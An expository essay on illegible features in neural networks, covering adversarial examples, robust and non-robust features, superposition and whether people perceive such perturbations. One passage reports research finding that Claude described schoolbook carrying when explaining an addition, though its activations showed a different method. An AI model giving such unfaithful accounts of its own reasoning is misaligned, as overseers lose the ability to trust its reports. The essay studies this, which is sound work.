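# Predictive features that humans cannot perceive, and the limits of explaining them

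## What does it mean for a feature to predict well and yet be unreadable to people?

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a photograph, a chess position or a sentence, into a prediction. Its designers choose the training data and procedure, but nobody writes the rule that the finished network applies. That rule often relies on patterns that people do not see, do not use or have no word for. Researchers have found faint pixel patterns that help predict what a photograph shows, signs of a patient's sex in retinal scans, and positional ideas in a chess program that were new to grandmasters. Such patterns are illegible features, meaning that, at least for now, people either cannot perceive them or can perceive them but cannot describe or use them. Anyone who wants to check a network's predictions, or learn from them, has to take these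 features into account.

### From input to prediction

A greyscale photograph of 32 by 32 pixels enters a network as 1,024 numbers, one brightness value for each pixel. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is a new list of numbers, called the layer's activations. The next layer does the same to that list, and so on to the last layer, which computes a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, over many labelled examples, until the predictions mostly match the labels.

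Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge, and for the part of the network that responds to it. Researchers also disagree about what the internal part is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four candidates: a single neuron, a direction in activation space (a weighted mix of many neurons), an entry in a dictionary that a second network learns from the activations, and a node in a circuit that produces some behaviour.

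*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that takes an input and returns a number. A score for how furry a picture looks is a feature, and so is "pixel 87 plus pixel 412 minus pixel 903", though no person would think to compute it. The definition covers both everyday senses of the word, a pattern in the input and the internal quantity that tracks that pattern, which a network uses to make its prediction.

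With two labels, coded +1 and −1, Ilyas and colleagues write the final step of a classifier as

prediction = sign(b + w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …),

where x is the input, each f is a feature, each w is its weight and b is a constant. The features vote, and training gives weight to those that go with the right label. Nothing in the formula records whether a person could recognise the feature. Ears and a tail count for no more than an equally predictive smear of pixels, which is how networks come to use illegible features without anyone intending it.

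Held-out accuracy measures how well a model predicts, as the share of right answers it gives on examples that the developers kept out of training. A large network can memorise its training examples, so only held-out examples can show that it has found a pattern. But these usually come from the same source as the training examples, so a high score does not guarantee that the pattern holds elsewhere.

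Medical studies report the AUC more often than accuracy, because accuracy can be misleading when a disease is rare. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that calls everybody healthy is 99% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5.

An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that people see no difference, yet the network's answer changes. The change must have acted on something that affects the network but that people can't see, so adversarial examples are a natural place to look for illegible features.

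### Four ways to be unreadable

Some signals are usually too faint for people to notice, such as the traces that a camera and JPEG compression leave in a digital photograph. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that such traces influence the activations of general-purpose image networks enough to affect which pictures an image search ranks as most similar.

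People can see other predictive signals but make little use of them. They can see the texture of a cat's fur, for example, but recognise a cat mainly by its overall shape. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) describes an experiment in which Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that standard image networks relied on texture instead. When they trained networks on a large set of photographs repainted to keep the shapes but randomise the textures, the networks relied more on shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the conclusion that standard networks favour texture, based on experiments that suppress chosen cues.

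People can see some patterns but have no word for them. In 2016 the Go-playing program AlphaGo surprised the best human players with the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol, even though they could see every stone on the board. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suppose that some general concept lay behind the move, a pattern on the board that humans had not thought of and, in their view, still do not understand. A mild form of the problem occurs in translation. English speakers need a whole phrase for the Dutch "gezelligheid", a kind of warmth and cosiness in company. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and add that it need not have a natural human description. They also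 report that most research has focused on concepts that do have one.

Finally, a network might use an idea that people cannot grasp even with patient teaching. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this an alien concept. Confirming an example is hard, because anyone who explained the concept would show that it was not alien. One imaginable candidate is a rule that depends on thousands of interacting quantities and has no shorter summary. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, allows that networks may well perform computations with no succinct description that a person could follow, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) treats it as an open question whether humans can in principle understand the non-human concepts in language models.

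Sorting these cases matters because the remedy depends on the case. Software can amplify a faint trace until it becomes visible. For texture, people can look at the fur instead of the outline. If a pattern has no name, people can give it one and learn to recognize it by practicing on many examples. None of these remedies would work for an alien concept, which could look from the outside exactly like a pattern that nobody has named yet.

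### Real signal, shortcut or artefact

Whether people can read a feature does not determine how reliable it is. A feature may track a pattern that holds wherever the network is used. It may be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. Or it may be an artefact of one network's training that carries no information about the label.

Nguyen cites a well-known shortcut in which image classifiers recognise a cow much more readily on grass than on a beach. People can see the grass, but classifiers could also use a shortcut that people can't see, such as the traces a camera leaves in its pictures. If one photographer had taken all the cat pictures in a collection with the same camera, its trace would predict "cat" very well in that collection but fail on cat pictures taken with other cameras.

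Artefacts are a particular worry with adversarial examples, because an invisible change can flip a network's answer without carrying real information about the label. Ilyas and colleagues hold that such changes often do carry real information, but they acknowledge a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which another network cannot learn anything that applies to ordinary pictures.

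Artefacts and shortcuts therefore need separate checks. A second network and new data from the same source can expose an artefact, but exposing a shortcut requires data from a different source, such as another camera or hospital. Asking people whether the pattern looks sensible does not expose either.

### A thousand weak pixels

A signal can be nearly perfect and still be invisible. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task that shows how this is possible, and a simplified version can be understood with school statistics.

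In a simple example, each picture has 1,000 pixels and belongs to class A or class B. Each pixel's value averages +0.1 in class A and −0.1 in class B, with independent random noise whose standard deviation is 1, ten times the size of the signal. Someone who sees a single pixel and guesses A when it is positive will be right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Averaging all 1,000 pixels leaves the signal at 0.1, because every pixel shares it. The noise partly cancels, and its standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of pixels, to 1/√1000, or about 0.032. The signal is now more than three times the noise, up from a tenth, and the guess is right about 99.9% of the time. The AUC rises from 0.56 for one pixel to above 0.9999 for the average.

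An adversary who can alter every pixel by 0.2 can reverse nearly every answer. Subtracting 0.2 from each pixel of a class A picture gives the pixels a mean of −0.1, exactly as in class B. The change is only a fifth of the noise already in the picture.

| Pixels averaged | Right answers | Right answers after a shift of 0.2 against the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| 10 | 62.4% | 37.6% |
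| 100 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Class A pictures are slightly brighter overall, and a person might notice that. We can remove this cue by choosing half the pixels at random and making them slightly darker in class A instead of brighter. The two classes then have the same overall brightness, but a classifier that has learned which pixels are brighter and which are darker does exactly as well as before. A strong signal can therefore be spread across so many pixels that people can't recognize any part of it.

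The original task had one more input, which agrees with the class 95% of the time and which a small shift cannot flip. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier for this task that is right at least 99% of the time on ordinary data must rely on the many weak inputs, and that the adversary can then reduce its accuracy to 19% or less. They looked for the same reliance on weak inputs in real data, a standard set of handwritten digits. A classifier trained in the ordinary way gave weight even to pixels only weakly linked to the label, while one trained to withstand small changes did not use those pixels. The researchers cautioned that when training data are limited, some of these weak links can be noise.

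The trade-off is now best treated as history. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concluded that it is not intrinsic to image classification, because pictures of different classes in the usual test sets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and hard to fool. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objected that the shifted inputs are not proper adversarial examples under its own definition. That objection has some merit. In a world made only of those 1,000 pixels, a class A picture shifted by 0.2 is statistically a class B picture, and a classifier that labels it B is arguably correct. The label is wrong only when judged by human perception, since a person would see no change in the picture. Neither objection changes the arithmetic of the average.

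### Faithful and merely convincing explanations

People can't see the average of 1,000 pixels, but it is easy to explain how a classifier uses it. The classifier adds up the pixel values, each with the right sign, and checks whether the total is positive. That explanation is complete and true, but it doesn't help people see the pattern. A heat map, a common kind of explanation that colours the parts of an input by their importance, would be evenly tinted. Most people would find a false map, with a bright patch on an ear, far more persuasive.

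*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations, which match how the network reached its output, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. When a user asks the company's model Claude how it added 36 and 59, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The researchers traced the activations and found two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit.

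Carrying the 1 also gives 95, so nobody could catch the discrepancy from the answer alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call the schoolbook account behaviourally faithful because it yields the same output. It would not meet their stricter standard of explanatory faithfulness, because its intermediate steps do not match the network's activations.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but they would learn nothing true about how the model reasons. People also cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because they would need to know already how the model works, and then they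 would not need the explanation. A better test is to intervene, for example by deleting the words that the explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes.

Some well-known explanation methods fail even crude tests of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues note that certain heat-map techniques are insensitive to the network's parameters, and a map that stays the same when the weights change cannot show what the weights do. Perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, since any explanation shorter than the network leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose judging faithfulness by degree. But Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a readable but unfaithful explanation can create unjustified confidence and obscure how a model fails. This risk is greatest when the feature is illegible, because nobody can tell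 from looking at the input that the explanation is wrong.

Two questions remain. Which illegible features exist outside toy models, and how many of them are real signals? Does each one have a faithful explanation that people can understand?

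## Are the patterns behind adversarial examples real features of the data?

An adversarial perturbation usually looks like coloured static when it is amplified enough for people to see. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that this static often contains patterns that are common in ordinary photo collections, and that standard attacks work by flipping those patterns. Other researchers have since measured how often this is true, and some now attribute much of networks' vulnerability to attack to how they store what they learn.

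### What counts as a non-robust feature

As in the formula for a classifier's vote, the label y is either +1 or −1. Every feature f is rescaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With E standing for an average over the data, Ilyas and colleagues distinguish:

- **ρ-useful features**, for which E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ above zero. The product y·f(x) is positive whenever the feature points to the right class, so a higher ρ means a better predictor.
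- **γ-robustly useful features**, for which E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ above zero. The minimum runs over every change δ that the adversary may make to the input.
- **Useful, non-robust features**, which are ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but are not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

In the toy example, the average of 1,000 weak pixels has a usefulness of 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. Shifting every pixel by 0.2 lowers it to −0.95.

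People decide which changes the adversary may make, and they pick changes they can't notice. Whether a feature counts as non-robust therefore depends partly on what humans can see.

The definition is also loose. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls it vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real data. For example, one could take a score for furriness and add a term that is zero on every real photograph but changes sharply when a photograph is slightly altered. The new score predicts "cat" exactly as well as the old one, and a tiny change to the image can reverse it, yet the data contain no new pattern. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, constructs a similar feature by combining a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Ilyas and colleagues accept the point but reply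 that their experiments rule such mixtures out, so their case depends on those experiments.

### Photographs rebuilt from robust features

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture consists of 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 1. The adversary may change these values as long as the square root of the summed squared changes is at most 0.5. If the changes are spread evenly, each value shifts by less than 1% of the brightness range.

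Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. For this they needed a network that made little use of such features, which they produced by adversarial training. In adversarial training, an attack alters each training image in the way that most increases the network's error, and the network learns to give the altered image its correct label.

For each photograph, such as one of a frog, the researchers recorded the activations in the robust network's second-to-last layer, which the final layer uses to classify the image. They then took a randomly chosen photograph, adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations, and labelled it "frog". Because the starting photographs were chosen at random, anything that predicts "frog" across the new collection should come from the robust network's features. They trained a new network on this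 collection in the ordinary way, without adversarial attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

| Training | Ordinary test images | Perturbed by up to 0.25 | Perturbed by up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original photographs, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
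| Rebuilt from the robust network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training produced a fragile network from the original photographs and a noticeably less fragile one from the rebuilt images, so the training images must partly explain the fragility. The control used images rebuilt from the ordinary network. These tended to look like the random photographs they started from, so most of their labels seemed wrong to a person. A network trained on them still classified 87.7% of real photographs correctly.

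Still, 48% is far below 82%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found a wider gap with a different kind of attack, which can change every pixel value by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. Under this attack, a network given adversarial training got 61.6% of answers right, and one trained on the rebuilt images got 2.0%. To find out why, they used the second network to rebuild the photographs again. The new pictures resembled those an ordinary network produces. Non-robust features had returned, apparently because robust features are partly made of non-robust ones. The robust dataset is thus evidence that data matter, but it is not as free of non-robust features as its name suggests.

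### Learning from wrong labels

The better-known experiment takes the opposite approach and tries to leave only non-robust features useful. For example, the researchers use an attack to perturb a photograph of a bird by at most 0.5, so that an ordinary network classifies it as "cat", and then label it "cat". To a person, nearly every picture in the resulting training set looks mislabelled.

Ilyas and colleagues made two such sets. In the random set, each picture's target class is chosen at random. In the shifted set, the target is the next class in a fixed order, so every bird is assigned "cat" and every deer is assigned "dog". The researchers trained new networks on each set and tested them on unperturbed photographs with the correct labels. They used both CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs of animals in nine groups, such as dogs, turtles and insects.

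| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet.

The new network recognises real cats, even though it learned the label "cat" from pictures of other things with perturbations added. The perturbations must therefore contain something that real cat photographs contain too. If they had only exploited a blind spot in the original network, using a pattern unconnected with cats, the new network might have learned to label that pattern "cat". But this would not have helped it classify real cat photographs, which would not contain the pattern.

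The shifted set is the more severe test because the visible content of its pictures is consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that learned to call things that look like birds "cat" would be right about nearly all its training examples and wrong about real birds. Ilyas and colleagues found that a network trained on this set gave ordinary photographs the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label, which it would have learned from the visible content, only 16.2% of the time. When they used a robust network to make the perturbations, the new network gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time. Perturbations of that size can add very little that a robust network responds to, so the new network could learn only from the visible content.

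The networks trained on the relabelled pictures also did well above chance on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with somewhat different pictures, so what they had learned was not specific to the original test photographs. They scored 55% after training on the random set and 44% after training on the shifted set.

Ilyas and colleagues use the same idea to explain why an attack made for one network often fools another. If both networks have learned the same fragile patterns from the data, an attack that flips those patterns will affect both. The researchers trained five network designs on the shifted set, and the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from that set.

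### Leaks and copies

The online journal Distill published six comments on the work, with replies, in August 2019. Two of the comments propose a more mundane explanation of the relabelling result.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that visible features in the random set might still help predict its labels. The labels start out unrelated to what the pictures show, so even a slight nudge of a visible feature towards the assigned label would give a network something to learn from. Goh found that this leak can account for a small amount of test accuracy. The shifted set does not have this problem, because a nudge too slight for people to notice cannot outweigh a whole visible bird that points to the wrong answer.

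*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Eric Wallace, 2019) suggests that the new network is just copying the old one. Every picture in the relabelled sets has the label that the old network gives it, and enough of a network's answers, right or wrong, might be enough to reconstruct its behaviour. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that the experiment works when the two networks have different designs, so the new network cannot be copying the old one's weights. It copies features, and if those features were useless on real photographs, the copy would be useless too. I think the reply succeeds. Nakkiran's experiment supports it, because its labels agree with the old network just as well but teach nothing about real photographs.

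Engstrom and colleagues also welcomed a comment from Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, who had trained networks to classify pictures using only their high-frequency content, the finest detail, which looks meaningless to people. This is evidence, independent of adversarial attacks, that patterns people can't make sense of can be useful for classification.

### Perturbations with nothing in them

Nakkiran tried to make adversarial examples that contain no features of the target class. The usual attack repeatedly changes the pixels a little in whatever direction raises the target's score. If the target is "aeroplane", that may make a picture of a dog slightly bluer, and pictures of aeroplanes do tend to be blue. To prevent this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Each step of his attack pushes the network under attack towards the wrong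 class and the ten others towards the right one, so that the only changes left are those that affect the network under attack alone.

Both attacks fooled the network they targeted at least 98% of the time. Nakkiran then tested the examples on a newly trained network and used them to repeat the shifted-label experiment.

| Attack | Fresh network gives the target class | After training on the shifted set: correct label | After training on the shifted set: shifted label |
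|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, limit on each pixel | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on each pixel | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Usual, limit on total distance | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on total distance | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With his perturbations, the new network learned only the visible content. An adversarial example can therefore be a mere bug, with no hidden pattern to explain.

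The rows for the usual attack show that networks trained on the shifted set do not always follow the hidden patterns more than the visible ones. Engstrom and colleagues stress that these networks follow the hidden patterns more, and that held in their own experiment and in Nakkiran's when he limited the total distance. When he instead limited the change to each pixel, the networks followed the visible content more, by 40.4% to 23.7%. The hidden patterns were still informative, since 23.7% is far above what the visible content alone would give.

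Nakkiran also showed that bugs can arise where the data have no fragile patterns. He made pictures that were all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels and one label in ten wrong. A simple rule for this task withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, but changes of 0.01 were enough to fool a standard network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels. The same network was robust when training was stopped early.

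Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features, only that fixing bugs would not eliminate the ones that do. This leaves open what share come from features, which Crawford and colleagues measured. For each network under attack, they trained four others in the same way but with different random initializations, and compared the four networks' average predictions on the original and perturbed pictures. They divided the difference by the typical difference between real pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changes the other networks' predictions about as much as replacing a real bird with a real cat would. They count a perturbation as a bug if its score is near 0, because it then affects only the attacked network.

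On CIFAR-10, the answer depends on how much the attack can change each pixel. Among successful attacks limited to changes of 1/255 per pixel, 64% scored below 0.1. The share fell to 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255, and 0.2% at 8/255. Exploiting bugs apparently takes smaller changes than shifting a shared pattern, but attacks strong enough to shift a shared pattern nearly always do so.

Two further results make the division look real. Crawford and colleagues applied the same kinds of small random rotations, crops and colour changes that were used in the network's training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95% of the time, whereas 86% of examples made by Nakkiran's method returned to the correct label. They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights that can be changed slightly with little effect on the network's errors. It cut the share of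 bugs at 1/255 from 64% to 28% but did not change the force needed to shift the shared patterns. Adversarial training raised that force about fourfold.

However, the score measures only whether several networks react the same way, and networks of the same design, trained on the same pictures, could do so because they share a fault. Crawford and colleagues themselves expect bugs and features to lie on a continuum.

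### Small parts of visible things

If the hidden patterns are in the data, they could be artefacts, such as camera traces, with no connection to the animal in the picture, or they could be parts of things people can see. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many are parts of visible things, such as the texture of a dog's nose or the whiskers of a cat. Such a fragment would look like static on its own.

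They tested this by combining the two kinds of dataset that Ilyas and colleagues had invented. They trained a network on relabelled pictures, so that it should learn only non-robust features, and tested it on photographs rebuilt from a robust network. If the non-robust features had nothing to do with visible ones, the rebuilding would have left them out and the network would have done no better than guessing. It scored between 21% and 23% on rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures, against 10% for guessing, and between 24% and 31% on a nine-class set of animal photographs, against 11%.

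The leak Goh described could inflate those figures, so Springer and colleagues repeated the test with a network trained on shifted labels, for which any use of visible features should lower the score. The network scored 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, slightly better than guessing, and 22% to 24% on the animal photographs, about twice the rate for guessing. The overlap between hidden and visible patterns is therefore real, at least for the animals, but the experiment does not identify the parts involved, so the nose and whiskers are only illustrations.

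This account offers more hope of interpreting the features, because it places the pattern in the photograph, tied to an object that people already recognise. Much of the pattern's strangeness would come from seeing it as a perturbation, separated from that object. The later finding that non-robust features re-emerge from robust datasets is consistent with this account.

### Do the patterns matter without labels?

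Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that Ilyas and colleagues had tested usefulness only by training networks to predict labels. A meaningless mark stamped on every cat picture would pass that test. They argued that a real feature should also help networks that learn in other ways, and they tried three methods in which the main training uses no labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar activations to two altered versions of one photograph. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing patches, and in diffusion, it learns to remove added noise. A simple classifier is then trained to predict the class from the network's activations, to test how much they reveal about it.

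Li and colleagues divided each method's accuracy with the rebuilt images by its accuracy with ordinary photographs, and kept the lowest ratio across all the methods. On CIFAR-10, images rebuilt from robust features scored 0.791 and images rebuilt from non-robust features scored 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set with 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. Adversarial examples carried over well between label-trained networks of different designs, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the networks had the same design.

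Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. "Shortcut" seems to me the wrong word, since these features kept much of their predictive value on the newer photographs of CIFAR-10.1. Li and colleagues changed how the network learned. A network trained without the label "cat" is unlikely to pick out a faint texture that matters only for telling cats from dogs, but the texture may still be correlated with cats. Their result is evidence against the idea that these patterns make up a large part of the information in a picture. Whether a network comes to rely on them depends partly on the task people give it.

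### Interference between stored features

The dispute so far has been about what the images contain. Another explanation starts with superposition inside the network, where a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. It can store 100 features if their directions overlap a little, which works as long as few of them are active at once. The price is interference. If each feature i has a direction of length 1 and an activation aᵢ, the value that the network reads off for feature j is

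reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ·cos(i, j),

where the sum runs over all the other features and cos(i, j) measures how far their directions overlap. On ordinary inputs most of the aᵢ are zero and the sum is small. An adversary can make it large. Suppose that 100 features each overlap "cat" by 0.1, and that the adversary can raise any feature by at most 0.1. Raising "cat" directly adds 0.1 to its reading. Raising the 100 others adds another 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The perturbation would look like static because it is a hundred unrelated nudges, none of which need have anything to do with cats.

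In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then try to reconstruct them. These networks store more features when each feature is rarer in the data, so the researchers could increase superposition by making features rarer. Vulnerability to attack rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the network stored features in opposite pairs. Reducing vulnerability through adversarial training also reduced superposition. The network stored fewer features per dimension, and the overlap between features was about twice as large in a standard network as in a robust one.

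They then tested versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, with different amounts of adversarial training. Nobody can count the true features of such a network, so they measured superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of features and rebuild each activation from a few entries, and checked how accurate the rebuilt activations were. For a fixed number of entries, accuracy was higher for the more robust networks, which suggests less superposition. In the last stage of the network, an ordinary picture activated 126 dictionary features on average, an adversarial example from a weak, single-step attack activated 128, and one from a strong attack activated 351.

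In the toy networks, then, superposition causes vulnerability. In ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they have evidence only that changing robustness affects superposition, because they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network. Robust training might simply leave a network with fewer features to store.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made the account precise enough to predict individual attacks. In their toy task, each input supplies evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because the researchers knew the rule, they could work out the true class after any perturbation and count an attack as successful only if it changed the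 network's answer but not the true class.

If We is the matrix that maps inputs to the narrow layer, and wₛ and wₜ are the directions for the original and the target class, the most effective small perturbation is proportional to

Weᵀ(wₜ − wₛ).

An attack should therefore change each input in proportion to that input's overlap with the difference between the two class directions. The perturbations that a standard attack found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. When the layer was wide enough to give every class its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

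The same experiments suggest another reason attacks carry over between networks. When the inputs were unrelated, networks arranged their features differently each time, and 5% of attacks carried over. When certain classes tended to occur together in a fixed pattern, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% carried over. All these attacks caused errors under the task's own rule. Crawford and colleagues' score would count many of these shared errors as features of the data, so agreement between networks is weaker evidence of a pattern in the pictures than they need.

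Real image networks follow the theory less closely. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, another common design, with a narrow layer before the final vote, and tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that made the network label a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". When the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89, but the network got only 59% of ordinary pictures right. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer by making the network use fewer of its dimensions. Stevinson and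 colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary, and these results support little beyond that.

### In the picture or in the storage?

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to combine the two accounts. He used the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis but put 30 strong features and 70 weak ones in the data, using the weak ones to represent non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity he tried, while ordinary training kept all 100 at two of those levels. On this view, superposition falls because robust training discards the non-robust features, leaving the network with less to store.

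The set-up made this perfect match likely. Strong features were 30 times as large as weak ones, and the attack was a tenth of the length of a typical input, which is roughly 1 unit or more. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack could overwhelm any of them. The task was also to reconstruct the input, not to predict its class. The experiment shows that the proposed chain of causes can occur, but not that it explains what happens in ResNet18.

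If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the illegible pattern is in the photograph itself. It predicts "cat" even though people do not see it, so a network with unlimited capacity would still have reason to learn it. Changing how the network stores features would not make the pattern visible, and they add that explanations of such a network cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people. If superposition is the main cause, much of the illegibility comes from how the network stores features. The static then combines small changes to many features, each of which might be quite readable by itself, and a good dictionary of the network's features could in principle separate them.

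The relabelling experiment is the main obstacle to a pure storage account, because networks learned about real cats from the perturbations. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations carry interfering mixtures of features that are useful on real photographs, but they did not test this interpretation. A test would reduce superposition in an image network without changing its training pictures, then check whether a new network could still learn to recognise cats from the original network's adversarial examples. This is impractical for now, because Gorton and Lewis knew of no way to control superposition in a network of that size.

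## Can people see these patterns, and do better networks see more like people?

If the static in an adversarial example contains traces of real cats, people might pick up some of those traces too. Most researchers assumed they did not, and nobody tested this thoroughly until 2018. Researchers have since also studied whether larger, more accurate networks respond to pictures more as people do.

### Small changes, small effects

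Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed attacks that were more likely than usual to work on people. They made each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, and gave each network an extra first layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. Their 38 participants saw each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise to interrupt processing. With more time, people make so few mistakes that a small effect would be hard to measure. After each picture, participants pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

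The perturbations changed pixels by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, which is noticeable but would not usually change what an unhurried viewer called the picture. As a control, the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which preserves its strength but removes nearly all of its effect on networks. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on perturbed pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on perturbed pictures than on the controls. In another condition, neither available answer was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the perturbation's target more than half the time, which poor image quality alone would not explain.

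Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appears to be the same experiment and estimate that the perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. When they gave other participants unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rates were 13.5% with the perturbations and 8.9% with the control. They concluded that the large perturbations may simply have hidden useful parts of some pictures.

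Their main experiments therefore used much smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 brightness steps, and no time limit. Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side, such as an omelette perturbed towards "cat" and the same omelette perturbed towards "truck". The researchers sometimes asked which looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck, so always picking the sharper or the more distorted version would not help.

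Nearly 400 people took part in each of three variants of this experiment. On average, they chose the version that the networks favoured about 54% of the time in one variant and 56% in the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. With the smallest perturbations, people scored 52% in the variant with two target classes, while a network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations scored 85.3%. A person who noticed the relevant difference in one trial out of 25 and guessed in the rest would also score 52%.

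"Imperceptible" is too strong a word for these perturbations, because they influence people who are forced to choose between two nearly identical pictures. But the influence is too weak for anyone to use it to classify pictures reliably, and people still call a perturbed picture of an omelette an omelette.

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations made with convolutional networks, which apply small filters across a picture, and vision transformers, which can combine information from distant parts of it. The transformers' perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people found them more convincing. Veerabadran and colleagues concluded that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle regularities in natural images. This supports the view that many non-robust features are real patterns in photographs. But both teams made their perturbations with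 several networks at once, which favours patterns that networks share, so their results do not show that people respond to the bugs of a single network.

### Guessing the network's label

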